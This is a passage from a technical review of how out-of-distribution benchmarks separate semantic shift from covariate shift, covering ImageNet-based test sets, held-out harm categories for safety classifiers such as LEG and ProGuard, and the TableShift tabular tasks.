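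ResNet50 allows the most direct comparison with the earlier results, where the better detectors scored about 80 on a ResNet-50. Better detectors account for only part of the increase to 85.6, because Rozumnyi and colleagues also used a differently trained version of the network, removed mislabelled photographs from the known classes, and picked the best detector after seeing the results. At the threshold that accepts 95% of known-class images, the best detector on ResNet50 still wrongly accepted 64.1% of ImageNet-OOD images, compared with 18.8% on EVA02-L.

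CLIP and similar models rejected more ImageNet-OOD images when the extra words were closer to the known classes. On average, they wrongly accepted 66.3% of these images with the WordNet words, 55.5% with 20 lookalikes per known class suggested by a language model, and 53.6% with both lists. With the true names of the unseen classes, the average was 17.0%, so the main obstacle for these models seems to be knowing which words to include. In practice, nobody would have a complete list of those names in advance.

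Among other recent papers, *ClusterMine* (2025) and *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) test on ImageNet-OOD. Guglielmo and Masana, like Mondal and colleagues, instead use OpenOOD, a standard suite that does not include it. On OpenOOD, with ResNet-50, Mondal and colleagues' proposed detector beat the softmax baseline by 11.0 points on test sets far in meaning from ImageNet-1K, but by only 2.1 points on the nearer ones. The far sets also come from other image collections, so it is unclear how much of the larger gain comes from recognising new classes.

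## Measuring both shifts on ImageNet: paired test sets and a grid of subsets

ImageNet-OOD shows how a detector responds to new classes in a familiar style. Measuring how much it also responds to style requires test sets that vary each shift separately. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang et al.) pairs test sets of new classes with test sets of known classes in a new style. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Long, Zhang et al., 2024) instead sorts more than 11 million images by their distance from the training data, measured separately for content and style.

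### Grading new classes as easy or hard

For new classes, Wang and colleagues used the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which first appeared in *Open-Set Recognition* (2021). Vaze et al. (2022), in *The Semantic Shift Benchmark*, explain that earlier tests often left it unclear whether "unseen" images showed new objects from the same distribution or came from another distribution entirely, such as random noise. Their benchmark takes its unseen classes from ImageNet-21K and grades them:

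1. Measure the distance between two classes as the number of steps between them in the WordNet tree.
2. For each candidate class, add up its distances to all 1,000 known classes.
3. Sort the candidates by this total, and choose 1,000 distant classes as the easy set and 1,000 close ones as the hard set.

Each set has 50,000 images, as many as the known classes have in their own test set.

Total distance can rank a candidate with a close relative among the known classes as easier than one without. A candidate 2 steps from one known class and 14 steps from the other 999 has a total of 13,988, while a candidate 10 steps from every known class has a total of 10,000 and so counts as harder. Very general classes also get low totals because they are near the top of the tree, and they are more likely to include a known class. This may partly explain why so many images from the hard set failed the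 NINCO team's check.

The benchmark also covers narrower subjects. One part divides the 200 bird species in the CUB dataset into seen and unseen species, and grades the unseen ones by how closely their visual attributes match those of the seen species.

### Pairing new classes with new appearances

Wang and colleagues matched these sets with known classes whose appearance has changed:

| Training classes | New classes | Known classes, new appearance |
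|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-21K classes, easy and hard | ImageNet-C (corruptions), ImageNet-R (renditions) |
| Seen CUB species | Unseen CUB species, easy and hard | Waterbirds (birds pasted onto new backgrounds) |

The pairs do not completely isolate one kind of shift. ImageNet-R, for example, covers only some of the 1,000 classes, so it changes the class frequencies as well as the style.

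Behind the pairing is a model of how images arise. A hidden variable z generates both the image x and its attributes, such as colour or beak shape:

z ~ p(z), attribute i ~ p(yᵢ|z), x ~ p(x|z)

Y_S denotes the attributes that determine the class, and Y_C denotes the rest. In this notation, the later of their two definitions of semantic shift is q(Y_S) ≠ p(Y_S), and covariate shift is q(Y_C) ≠ p(Y_C).

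Since z generates both kinds of attribute, they can be correlated. Adding new species of fish, for instance, will usually also add pictures of water. The definitions also miss any change in how the two kinds of attribute are paired. Swapping the colours of the red and green digits described at the start leaves the frequency of each digit and each colour unchanged, so it counts as neither shift.

The table shows AUROC times 100 for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training.

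| Detector | Corrupted | Renditions | New ImageNet classes, easy | New ImageNet classes, hard | New birds, easy | New birds, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 64.6 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 75.0 | 88.1 | 79.4 |
| Max-Logit | 67.9 | 86.7 | 80.3 | 75.1 | 88.3 | 79.3 |
| Energy | 68.1 | 87.0 | 79.8 | 75.0 | 88.8 | 79.1 |

Wang and colleagues recommend Max-Logit and Energy, which have the best averages. But Max-Logit's lead over softmax comes almost entirely from known classes in a new style. It led by 6.2 points on renditions and 3.3 on corrupted photographs, but by at most 0.2 on new classes. This agrees with the results on ImageNet-OOD. A high score in the first two columns is undesirable for a developer who wants to find only new classes.

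A smaller experiment suggests a rough way to check whether new classes also differ in style from the training data. Wang and colleagues trained a network on four CIFAR-10 classes and recorded its strongest activations at several depths. In the early layers, which respond mainly to edges and textures, images of the other six classes produced much the same activations as images of the four training classes. The activations differed only in later layers. Photographs of house numbers, from another dataset, already produced different activations in the early layers. If a set of new classes does the same, it probably differs in style too.

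### Training on outliers

Outlier Exposure trains the network to give every class the same probability on a second set of images. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and Max-Logit as the detector, it raised the average AUROC on six other datasets from 94.4 to 98.6. On four tests with new classes from the same or similar collections, the average rose from 90.3 to 93.6.

Wang and colleagues then tried it on the larger benchmarks, taking outliers from either the scene collection Places or YFCC15M, a large collection of online photographs.

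| Test set | Ordinary training | Outliers from Places | Outliers from YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ImageNet classes, easy | 80.3 | 82.4 | 79.4 |
| New ImageNet classes, hard | 75.1 | 75.6 | 72.6 |
| New birds, easy | 88.3 | 79.2 | 75.2 |
| New birds, hard | 79.3 | 73.8 | 70.3 |
| Corrupted | 67.9 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
| Renditions | 86.7 | 80.5 | 82.0 |

Outliers from Places helped a little with new ImageNet classes, but every other score fell. Wang and colleagues attribute the earlier success to overlap between the outliers and the test images. On the small benchmarks, the images most similar to a test image were usually among the 300,000 training outliers. This happened much less consistently on the large benchmarks, and detection got worse as the distance between outliers and test images grew. Replacing the 300,000 images with YFCC15M also lowered the scores on the small benchmarks. Anyone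 testing whether a method can detect unfamiliar classes should therefore also check whether the outliers contain those classes.

In a 2025 experiment, Li and colleagues compared two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with outliers and one without. Training with outliers lowered accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10%, both on known classes from two other photograph collections and on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption. Training with outliers also did not improve detection on MNIST, whose digits look nothing like the outlier photographs.

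An ordinary test set might not reveal this drawback. In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, which used different outliers, accuracy on unshifted images fell only from 95.5% to 94.2%.

### Outlier-aware accuracy

AUROC ignores whether the classifier names the right class, so Wang and colleagues proposed a score that combines classification with detection. At a given threshold:

outlier-aware accuracy = (accepted images with the right class + flagged OOD images with the wrong class) / all test images

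The mean version averages this over N thresholds. In symbols, it is

mOAA = (1/N) × Σᵢ (aᵢ + bᵢ) / (|D_id| + |D_ood|)

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the two counts at threshold i, and the denominator is the number of ID and OOD images. Because a sketch that the classifier labels correctly counts only if the detector accepts it, the score doesn't reward flagging a familiar class just because it looks unusual.

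Suppose a test set has 100 ordinary photographs and 100 sketches, and the classifier gets 90 of the photographs and 40 of the sketches right. A detector accepts 85 of the correct photographs and 30 of the correct sketches, and flags 40 of the 60 misclassified sketches. Its score is (85 + 30 + 40)/200, or 0.775. Accepting everything would give 0.65, and flagging everything would give 0.30.

A perfect detector would reach only 0.95 here, because the 10 misclassified photographs count as errors whether it accepts them (their predicted class is wrong) or flags them (they aren't OOD). Averaging over all thresholds lowers the maximum further, since it includes thresholds nobody would use. A score of 1, which Wang and colleagues describe as perfect detection and recognition, is therefore unattainable in practice.

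With ordinary training, softmax had a mean of 0.661, compared with 0.658 for Max-Logit and 0.655 for Energy. Outlier Exposure with YFCC15M lowered all three to between 0.611 and 0.623. The detectors rank in the reverse of their order by average AUROC. The differences are tiny but fit the earlier finding that softmax is better at detecting errors.

### Sorting images into a grid

Long and colleagues argue that no sharp line separates known classes from new ones. They compare the problem to the sorites paradox, which asks how many grains a heap of sand can lose before it stops being a heap. Labels make the line look sharper than it is. "African bush elephant" can count as a new class when "African elephant" is a known one, as can "food" when "corn" is known. A photograph labelled "athlete" may also show a T-shirt, which is a known class. Long and colleagues therefore measure how far each image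 is from the training data, which also avoids the hours of manual checking that ImageNet-OOD needed.

#### Separating content from style

CLIP converts pictures and captions into lists of numbers, called features, in a shared space. Long and colleagues look for a way to rearrange these features so that the first half describes the content and the second half the style. They learn it from text, because changing one part of a caption is easy:

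1. Write a caption, such as "a sketch of a dog". Write a second with only the class changed ("a sketch of a car") and a third with only the style changed ("a photo of a dog").
2. Multiply the CLIP features of each caption by a matrix W, and cut the result in half.
3. Adjust W so that the two dog captions are closer in the first half, and the two sketch captions are closer in the second.
4. Apply the same W to the features of images.

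With d for the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two lists of features, training minimises two quantities:

content loss = d(dog sketch, dog photo) − d(dog sketch, car sketch) + α

style loss = d(dog sketch, car sketch) − d(dog sketch, dog photo) + α

The first uses only the first half of the features, and the second uses only the second half. The constant α sets the margin by which one distance should exceed the other. Another term keeps W close to orthogonal, so it acts like a rotation and loses no information.

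Long and colleagues then compute two distances for each ImageNet-21K image, one per half, to the tenth-nearest ImageNet-1K training image. Using the tenth-nearest image instead of the nearest reduces noise. They divide each distance into eight levels, which makes 64 subsets. The table shows the number of images in nine of them.

| | Semantic level 1 | Semantic level 4 | Semantic level 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
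| **Covariate level 1** | 472,201 | 103,532 | 898 |
| **Covariate level 4** | 8,397 | 291,404 | 217,905 |
| **Covariate level 8** | 0 | 174 | 38,703 |

Images with unfamiliar content also tend to have an unfamiliar style. Across the full grid, the average covariate level is 1.6 for images at semantic level 1 and 5.0 for images at semantic level 8. Choosing the most distant classes in ImageNet-21K to get a clear semantic shift would therefore also add a large covariate shift, even though all the images come from one collection.

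The nearest training image on one scale need not be the nearest on the other. If the training data had photographs of cats and sketches of dogs, a sketch of a cat could be close to the training data on both scales, even though the combination was new. The attribute definitions can miss new combinations in the same way.

#### Results along each axis

Long and colleagues tested eight detectors on a ResNet-50, comparing each subset with ordinary ImageNet-1K images. They left out subsets with too few images. To fill these gaps, they used an image generator to make 5,000 images for each of the 64 subsets, using 51 styles such as watercolour and papercut.

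The table gives the average change in AUROC, in points, for each additional level of shift. GradNorm scores an image using gradients with respect to the network's weights.

| Detector | Real images, semantic | Real images, covariate | Generated images, semantic | Generated images, covariate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | +5.6 | −2.0 | +2.3 | +0.2 |
| KNN | +6.6 | −2.2 | +3.3 | +1.7 |
| ASH | +5.6 | −1.7 | +3.5 | +0.8 |
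| Mahalanobis | +3.5 | −2.0 | +2.7 | +2.9 |
| GradNorm | +1.3 | −0.6 | +2.9 | −0.7 |

On real images, unfamiliar content made most detectors much better and unfamiliar style made them slightly worse. Both effects are probably larger than measured because some subsets are missing. Many of the missing subsets at high covariate levels have low semantic levels, where detection is hardest, so leaving them out makes high covariate levels look easier than they are.

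Several detectors did better on generated images with a stronger style. Long and colleagues suggest that the mild style changes in ImageNet-21K make the content harder to recognise, while drastic ones, such as papercut, make the detector flag the style itself. Generated images may also carry traces of the generator that make them easier to detect at every level. Each generated image's level comes from its prompt, so an image that didn't match its prompt could be in the wrong subset.

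#### Measuring purity with another model

The grid depends on how CLIP measures similarity. Long and colleagues treat CLIP as a fair "referee", assuming that its training data was large enough to cover everything in the benchmark. They test the two halves of its features by classifying images with each. The table gives the percentage classified correctly.

| Features | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
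|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70.1 | 44.4 | 64.8 |
| Semantic half | 67.5 | 43.1 | 66.8 |
| Covariate half | 7.3 | 2.6 | 0.8 |

The semantic half keeps nearly all the information about class, which is good evidence that the method works. But the covariate half keeps some too, since its 7.3% accuracy is well above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. A new class can therefore raise an image's covariate level even if the style is familiar. The test doesn't measure how much information about style remains in the semantic half.

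The benchmark is also circular, because CLIP's features define the semantic distance and detectors then do better if their scores rise with it. This favors detectors that represent images much as CLIP does. KNN, which also measures distance to the nearest training images, had the steepest semantic slope on real images, while GradNorm had one of the shallowest. Long and colleagues suggest that GradNorm may rely on low-level features that CLIP can't extract, in which case we can't tell from the grid whether the weakness lies in the detector or in CLIP. Sorting the images again with an unrelated model, or asking people to rate a sample, would show how far the levels depend on CLIP.

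Long and colleagues count lighting, artistic style and image processing as style, but treat backgrounds as content because ImageNet-21K has classes such as "beach" and "snow". Moving a bird from a forest to a beach is a covariate shift in Waterbirds but could be a semantic shift in the grid.

### Giving both groups the same styles

If the known and unseen classes have the same mix of styles, style alone can't separate them. Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) apply this idea in three benchmarks. The first is the division of ImageNet-1K's own labels mentioned earlier.

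**ImageNet-X** divides the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes into 500 known and 500 unseen, with 25,000 test images for each half. It groups classes by their direct parent in WordNet and splits each group in half. For example, dalmatians are known and Great Pyrenees are unseen. But there are 558 groups, so at least 116 of them contain only one class, which has no sibling in the other half.

**ImageNet-FS-X** adds renditions, corrupted images and newly collected photographs, and divides them by the same class lists. All nine CLIP-based detectors in the study scored between 3.7 and 7.3 points lower on it than on ImageNet-X, but their ranking hardly changed (rank correlation 0.90). The score pools all styles, so it also compares sketches of known classes with ordinary photographs of unseen classes. Scoring each style separately would show whether the detectors struggle to recognise new classes in sketches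 or mistake sketches for new classes.

**Wilds-FS-X** uses camera-trap pictures and satellite images. AUROC ranged from 58 to 79 on the camera-trap pictures and from 51 to 56 on the satellite images. The camera-trap scores are hard to interpret because the unseen group includes empty pictures. If a third of the test pictures are empty, as in iWildCam as a whole, about half of the pictures in the unseen group contain no animal.

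The top-ranked detector depended on the benchmark. NegLabel, which compares images with extra words, ranked first on a mixture of iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O (94.8) but eighth of nine on ImageNet-X (72.2). Wang, Vaze and Han (2025) released *Semantic Shift Benchmark Corruption (SSB-C)* for a related task, in which a model must sort unlabelled images into known and new categories. The unlabelled images in SSB-C can also come from new domains.

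*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same 15 corruptions to known and new classes. Averaged over five sets of new classes, softmax fell from 86.9 to 72.8, and ViM fell from 87.6 to 30.3, far below chance. The paper's detector, DART, adapts to each batch of test images and scored 89.1 on the corrupted images. It scored at least 93.0 on the four sets from other image collections but only 66.6 on ImageNet-O, whose classes come from ImageNet-21K. This suggests DART's large advantage depends partly on differences between collections.

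### New classes against recoloured known ones

*A Shared Encoder Is Not a Shared Task* (Oda, September 2026) tested the two shifts against each other, using five CIFAR-10 classes as the known classes. Some batches of test images showed known classes unchanged, some showed them with altered colours or lighting, and in others half the images came from new classes. The softmax, Energy and Mahalanobis scores separated the batches with new classes from the unchanged batches with an AUROC of 0.94 to 1.00, but separated them from the altered batches with an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.57.

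Testing only against unchanged images would have made the problem look nearly solved. The figures depend on how strongly Oda altered the images, since a milder change would be easier to tell from a new class. With a larger pretrained network and 50 known classes from CIFAR-100, the standard scores reached 0.65 to 0.68 against recoloured images.

Oda's alternative compares an old batch with a new one by training two small networks to tell them apart. One receives only the image features, and the other also receives the labels. If the labels don't help, the appearance has changed but the labelling rule hasn't. If they do, the rule has changed or new classes have appeared, and the method calls both cases "other". It separated new classes from recoloured ones with an AUROC of 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on CIFAR-100.

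As Oda points out, the comparison with standard detectors is uneven, because those detectors work on single images without labels. Predicted labels would not replace true ones, since a label computed from an image adds no information to it. The need for labels limits the method's use after deployment, but benchmark designers usually have labels for both sides of a split and could use the method to check their test sets.

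## Unseen harm categories in safety classifiers

A safety classifier, or guardrail, flags harmful requests to a language model, and some guardrails also flag harmful responses. Developers train them on examples of known harms, such as fraud, violence and privacy violations, but users will eventually ask for something harmful that the training data didn't cover. Researchers simulate this by leaving some harm categories out of training and then testing the classifier on those categories.

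When a harm category is held out of training, the kind of shift depends on how coarse the classifier's labels are, as with ImageNet-OOD. If the classifier names the harm category, the held-out category is an unseen class, and every label it can output for those inputs is wrong. If it outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", a request for help with fraud belongs to the "unsafe" class whether or not the training data included fraud. The held-out category is then a new kind of input within a known class, which is covariate shift.

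### Removing topics from the training data: LEG

Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, tested a small safe-or-unsafe classifier called LEG, which also marks the words behind each decision. They used WildGuardMix, a dataset introduced in *WildGuard* (2024) that sorts harmful prompts into 13 categories plus "other harms". The procedure was:

1. Choose four categories at random.
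2. Remove every training prompt in those categories.
3. Train LEG on the rest, with the same safe and unsafe labels.
4. Compare it with a fully trained LEG on test prompts from the four categories.

In the table, the prompt counts come from *WildGuard* and the F1 scores from Islam and Surdeanu. The last two columns are calculated from them.

| Category | Training prompts removed | Test prompts | F1, full training | F1, category removed | Caught, full training | Caught, category removed |
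|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False or misleading information | 4,084 | 44 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 43 | 43 |
| Violence and physical harm | 2,901 | 40 | 98.7 | 100.0 | 39 | 40 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 2,280 | 60 | 89.9 | 88.9 | 49 | 48 |
| Copyright violations | 1,771 | 31 | 87.3 | 62.2 | 24 | 14 |

All the test prompts in a category are harmful, so false positives are impossible and F1 depends only on how many prompts the classifier catches. LEG caught 14 of the 31 copyright prompts, which gives an F1 of 2 × 14 / (14 + 31) = 0.622. Islam and Surdeanu call this score "still reasonable", but LEG missed 17 of the prompts.

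Results for the other three categories stayed within one prompt of full training. This is encouraging, but each category has at most 60 test prompts and the scores come from a single training run, so the test could have missed a real loss of a few points. Related categories may also have helped. The training data still included 1,482 prompts about causing material harm through misinformation, which probably resemble the held-out prompts about false information. Copyright has no similarly close category. Removing a whole group of related categories would be a harder test.

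Removing only harmful prompts also introduces some label shift. Based on the counts in *WildGuard*, the harmful share of the training prompts falls from 57% to 50%, which could make the classifier less likely to flag prompts of any kind. Removing the same number of harmful prompts at random from all categories would control for this. Reporting false alarms on safe prompts would also help, because a classifier that flagged everything would score 100 on each of these categories.

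### Removing categories from the list: ProGuard

*ProGuard* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a guardrail trained to name the harm in text, images and combinations of the two. The researchers collected 87,024 examples, split about equally among the three types, and defined 11 harm categories with 28 subcategories. Three AI models labelled each harmful example, and the researchers kept those on which at least two models agreed.

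ProGuard receives the list of categories in its prompt. During training, Yu and colleagues randomly deleted categories from the list. The correct output was the right category if it was still listed, and otherwise a statement that none fitted, with a suggested category name. For testing, they removed a random half of the categories from each of several lists, including lists from other datasets.

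The table gives F1 for recognising that a harm is outside the list, and a score from 0 to 100 for naming that harm. The naming score uses a language model's text features to measure how close the suggested name is to the true name or its synonyms. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini are commercial models that predate ProGuard.

| Test data | F1, ProGuard-7B | F1, GPT-4o-mini | F1, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Naming, ProGuard-7B | Naming, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
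|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGuard, text | 56.9 | 31.7 | 17.1 | 32.6 | 11.3 |
| ProGuard, text and image | 60.3 | 43.0 | 30.4 | 26.9 | 4.4 |
| ProGuard, images | 57.6 | 48.4 | 15.0 | 18.8 | 4.6 |
| Aegis2.0 | 63.6 | 35.7 | 31.8 | 20.3 | 15.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 67.9 | 33.9 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 36.5 |
| BeaverTails-V | 63.1 | 51.1 | 43.2 | 16.0 | 4.9 |
| LlavaGuard | 66.9 | 57.1 | 19.4 | 6.0 | 13.3 |

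The commercial models tended to force harms into one of the remaining categories. ProGuard did this less, but its F1 scores were mostly no higher than a model that always answered "outside" might get. If half of the harmful examples were outside the shortened list, such a model would have a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%, which ProGuard-7B exceeded on only two of the seven test sets. Yu and colleagues do not report the size of each test set or the share of examples outside the list, so the true baseline could be higher or lower.

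The categories were also missing only from the list. ProGuard was trained on examples from every category in its own taxonomy, and its training data also drew on Aegis2.0, BeaverTails-V and LlavaGuard. The experiment tests whether the model can detect that a list is incomplete, which is useful when customers ban different things. It provides little evidence about harms that were absent from the training data. Testing for those would require removing a category from the training examples too, as in the LEG experiment.

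The naming score also favours ProGuard, which was trained using that score as a reward. However, human experts comparing pairs of suggested names agreed with the score's ranking more than 80% of the time in every category.

### When one prompt belongs to several categories

Suppose a designer holds out privacy violations from training to test a classifier on an unseen harm category. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes the example request "write malware that steals personal data", which is both a privacy violation and a request for malware. If the dataset labels it only as malware, it stays in the training set, and the classifier learns something about privacy violations before being tested on them. This leakage makes the classifier look better at handling new harms than it is.

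When a dataset has only one label per prompt, examples of a held-out harm can remain in training unnoticed. In *Aegis2.0* (2025), annotators could assign several harm categories to an example. The example's "primary" category is the one most annotators chose, with ties broken at random. If 1,000 prompts involve privacy but only 600 have it as their primary category, removing those 600 leaves 400 privacy prompts in training. Catch-all categories could also include prompts about a held-out topic. WildGuardMix, for example, has 7,653 training prompts under "other harms".

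In a study of how generative models produce harmful responses, Orgad and colleagues used examples of one harm category and tested on another, leaving out any example that belonged to both. Designers could filter a classifier's training data in the same way. It would be sensible to check the remaining examples by hand, since labels can miss an overlap, and to require a minimum number of them, such as 50, for the same reason as dropping rare classes.

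The filter has to be repeated for each pair, because malware examples that are safe to use when testing on privacy may not be when testing on hate speech. For a classifier trained on many categories at once, the equivalent is to remove every training example that involves Y, whatever its primary label.

Overlap causes a different problem when categories are removed only from a list. The OpenAI Moderation taxonomy has eight categories, including three pairs in which one is a special case of the other: hate and threatening hate, violence and graphic violence, and sexual content and sexual content involving minors. If "threatening hate" is removed and "hate" stays, "hate" is a correct answer for a threatening message, but ProGuard's test would count it as a mistake. When half of the eight categories are removed at random, the chance that at least one pair loses its narrower category but keeps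 the broader one is 63%.

Designers can also write categories that don't overlap. *Shieldstral* (2026) uses 90 test categories defined so that each example fits exactly one. They differ from the training categories in name, scope and detail but cover similar harms, so the test measures how well a classifier follows new category boundaries, not how well it handles entirely new harms.

### Categories with little training data

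A harm category can cause problems even when it is partly represented in the training data. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (May 2026), Kumar, Smith and Yadav compared the harm categories in a training set with those in three common safety benchmarks. They studied generative models trained to refuse harmful requests, so the error rates they report are not classifier error rates.

The training set had 10,931 prompts, each with a safe and an unsafe response. GPT-4o-mini sorted the training and test prompts into 11 harm categories and an "other" group. The table shows some of the rates of harmful responses after standard training, averaged over three models.

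| Category | Training prompts (%) | Test prompts (%) | Harmful responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4 | 17.3 | 7.1 |
| Illegal activity | 26.1 | 24.8 | 21.6 |
| Economic harm | 3.4 | 7.6 | 32.6 |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5 | 6.4 | 36.2 |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1 | 11.8 | 24.2 |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| **All categories below 5% of training** | 14.0 | 38.6 | 29.7 |
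| **All other categories** | 86.3 | 61.3 | 16.5 |

Models did worse on the categories with little training data, but the amount of data can't be the only reason. The rarest category, child sexual abuse, produced no harmful responses. Some other rare categories, such as political campaigning and unqualified professional advice, are also harder to define.

The per-category rates can be used to estimate the effect of label shift, just as per-class recalls can be used to calculate accuracy. The overall rate of harmful responses is about 22% with the test set's mix of categories and would be about 19% with the training set's mix. Without the "other" group, which contains prompts that are not clearly harmful, the difference is larger, at 20% versus 15%.

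The prompts within each category probably changed too. Kumar and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell training prompts from test prompts, and it reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 on each benchmark. The AUROC was 0.50 when they used the same method to tell two halves of the training set apart. If only the mix of categories had changed, the best possible AUROC for the three benchmarks combined would be about 0.68. The benchmarks therefore combine label shift with a large change in the inputs.

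Data for classifiers can be even more uneven. In *SafeVision* (2025), which describes an image guardrail, sexual content makes up 62% of the 524,875 training images but only 4% of the 2,454 test images. The weapons and substance abuse category rises from 5% of the training images to 47% of the test images, so overall accuracy on the test set depends heavily on that category.

### Keeping the categories and changing the source, wording or language

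Testing a classifier on another dataset usually changes more than the source of the prompts. When Islam and Surdeanu trained the mid-sized version of LEG on WildGuardMix, its F1 on unsafe prompts was 86.9 on that dataset and 55.3 on ToxicChat, a collection of real chatbot prompts. Fewer than 7% of ToxicChat's prompts are unsafe, compared with 44% of the WildGuardMix test prompts. A classifier that caught 85% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 10% of safe ones on both datasets would score about 86 on the first and 53 on the second, so label shift could explain nearly the whole drop.

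Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, came closer to changing only the wording. They had a language model paraphrase responses, used the same model to discard paraphrases that changed the meaning, and ran six guardrails on the rest. In one example, a guardrail gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

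Fewer than 1% of the responses that a guardrail had confidently rated safe had any paraphrase that changed the label, compared with between 36% and 75% of those confidently rated unsafe. The second result calls for caution because this group was probably small, given that three of the guardrails had rates of exactly 50%, 60% and 75%. A response counts even if only one of its many paraphrases changed the label. A language model may also soften a toxic sentence when it paraphrases it, in which case the new label would be correct.

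Safe responses changed label more often when the paraphrases used more unusual styles, imitating Shakespeare, legal documents, melodrama or pirates. The share with a changed label rose from 0.3% to 6.5% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard and from 0.1% to 18.9% for the Granite Guardian of the same size. Training the guardrails to give paraphrases the same score reduced label changes among unsafe responses in these styles but raised them among safe ones, to 10.0% for Llama Guard and 26.9% for Granite Guardian.

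Translating every prompt into every language can keep both the harm categories and their proportions fixed. *MrGuard* (2025) uses such a parallel dataset to measure how often a guardrail gives the same label in English and in another language, including languages missing from its training data. The test also needs the correct labels, because a guardrail could miss the same harmful request in both languages.

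The translations also need checking. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), a study of generative models in ten languages, found that severe mistranslations caused some of the largest apparent differences between languages. If a translation turns a harmful request into a harmless one, the original label is wrong for the translated request, and a guardrail that lets it through is correct.

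## Checking a finished split: TableShift and WhyShift

Even a careful sampling procedure can leave both label shift and covariate shift in one split, and people who download a benchmark may know little about how its makers chose the examples. Both designers and users can check the finished split. The easiest check needs only the labels and one classifier's predictions on the ID and OOD test sets.

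### Dividing a drop in accuracy into two parts

Let p(y) be the share of class y in the ID test set and a(y) the classifier's accuracy on that class. Let q(y) and b(y) be the same quantities in the OOD test set. The drop in overall accuracy is

gap = Σ p(y) a(y) − Σ q(y) b(y)

Adding and subtracting Σ q(y) a(y) gives

gap = Σ (p(y) − q(y)) a(y) + Σ q(y) (a(y) − b(y))

The first part is the loss that the new class mix would cause if accuracy on each class stayed the same. The second is the loss from changes within classes. Here is an example with two classes:

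| | ID share | ID accuracy | OOD share | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 90% | 95% | 50% | 90% |
| Class 2 | 10% | 60% | 50% | 50% |

Overall accuracy falls from 91.5% to 70.0%, a gap of 21.5 points. The change in class mix accounts for 14 points (0.4 × 0.95 − 0.4 × 0.60), and lower accuracy within each class accounts for the other 7.5 (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10). Even if the designer had called this a covariate-shift split, most of the loss would have come from the change in class mix.

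In a pure label-shift split, the second part should be close to zero. In a covariate-shift split with fixed class frequencies, the first part should be zero.

The division depends on which term is added and subtracted. Using Σ p(y) b(y) instead gives 16 points for the class mix and 5.5 for changes within classes. Neither version is more correct, so it is best to report both. With 1,000 examples in each test set, sampling noise gives the 7.5 points a standard error of about 2.8, mainly because class 2 has only 100 ID examples.

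The second part also doesn't show what changed within the classes. Either blurrier photographs or stricter annotators could produce the 7.5 points. The formula applies to accuracy, so it can't divide the macro F1 gaps in the camera-trap benchmarks.

With two classes, the first part simplifies to the change in class 1's share times the difference in ID accuracy between the classes, here 0.4 × 0.35.

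### TableShift: 15 tasks and their class frequencies

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) presents 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks built from surveys, medical records and other tables. Each task holds out one or more domains as the OOD test set. The table shows the share of "yes" labels in each test set and the accuracy lost by a tuned standard model that combines many decision trees.

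| Prediction | Held-out domain | "Yes" labels, ID → OOD (%) | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next answer correct (ASSISTments, an online tutor) | 10 schools | 69.5 → 43.7 | 34.5 |
| Late payment on a home-equity loan | Applicants with poor credit-risk estimates | 25.5 → 56.9 | 22.6 |
| Public health insurance | People with disabilities | 22.4 → 63.6 | 14.5 |
| Low college completion rate | Six types of institution | 12.7 → 31.1 | 11.2 |
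| Death in hospital after intensive care | Patients with public insurance | 8.5 → 12.4 | 6.3 |
| Sepsis within six hours | More than 47 hours in intensive care | 1.2 → 7.5 | 6.1 |
| Hospital readmission | Emergency-room admissions | 41.6 → 49.4 | 5.9 |
| High blood lead in children | Poorer households | 2.9 → 8.0 | 5.1 |
| Diabetes | Everyone except non-Hispanic white people | 12.7 → 17.4 | 4.5 |
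| High blood pressure | Overweight or obese people | 40.2 → 58.4 | 4.4 |
| Intensive-care stay over three days | Medicare patients | 39.8 → 45.6 | 3.4 |
| Voting | Southern states | 80.4 → 75.4 | 2.6 |
| Food stamps | East South Central states | 19.1 → 22.0 | 2.4 |
| Unemployment | People without a high-school education | 3.4 → 5.2 | 1.3 |
| Income above $56,000 | New England | 32.1 → 39.8 | 1.3 |

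Gardner and colleagues measure label change by squaring the difference between the two shares. For ASSISTments, this gives (0.695 − 0.437)², or about 0.067. Across all tasks and 19 kinds of model, label change correlated with the loss of accuracy at about 0.7. For the 15 losses in the table alone, the correlation is about 0.64. With so few tasks, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9.

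TableShift also reports that ID accuracy and label change together explain more than 99% of the variation in OOD accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where public insurance has two and a half times the label change of ASSISTments but less than half the accuracy loss. A regression without an intercept can produce such a high figure because it measures variation from zero instead of from the average.

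#### What the two-part formula adds

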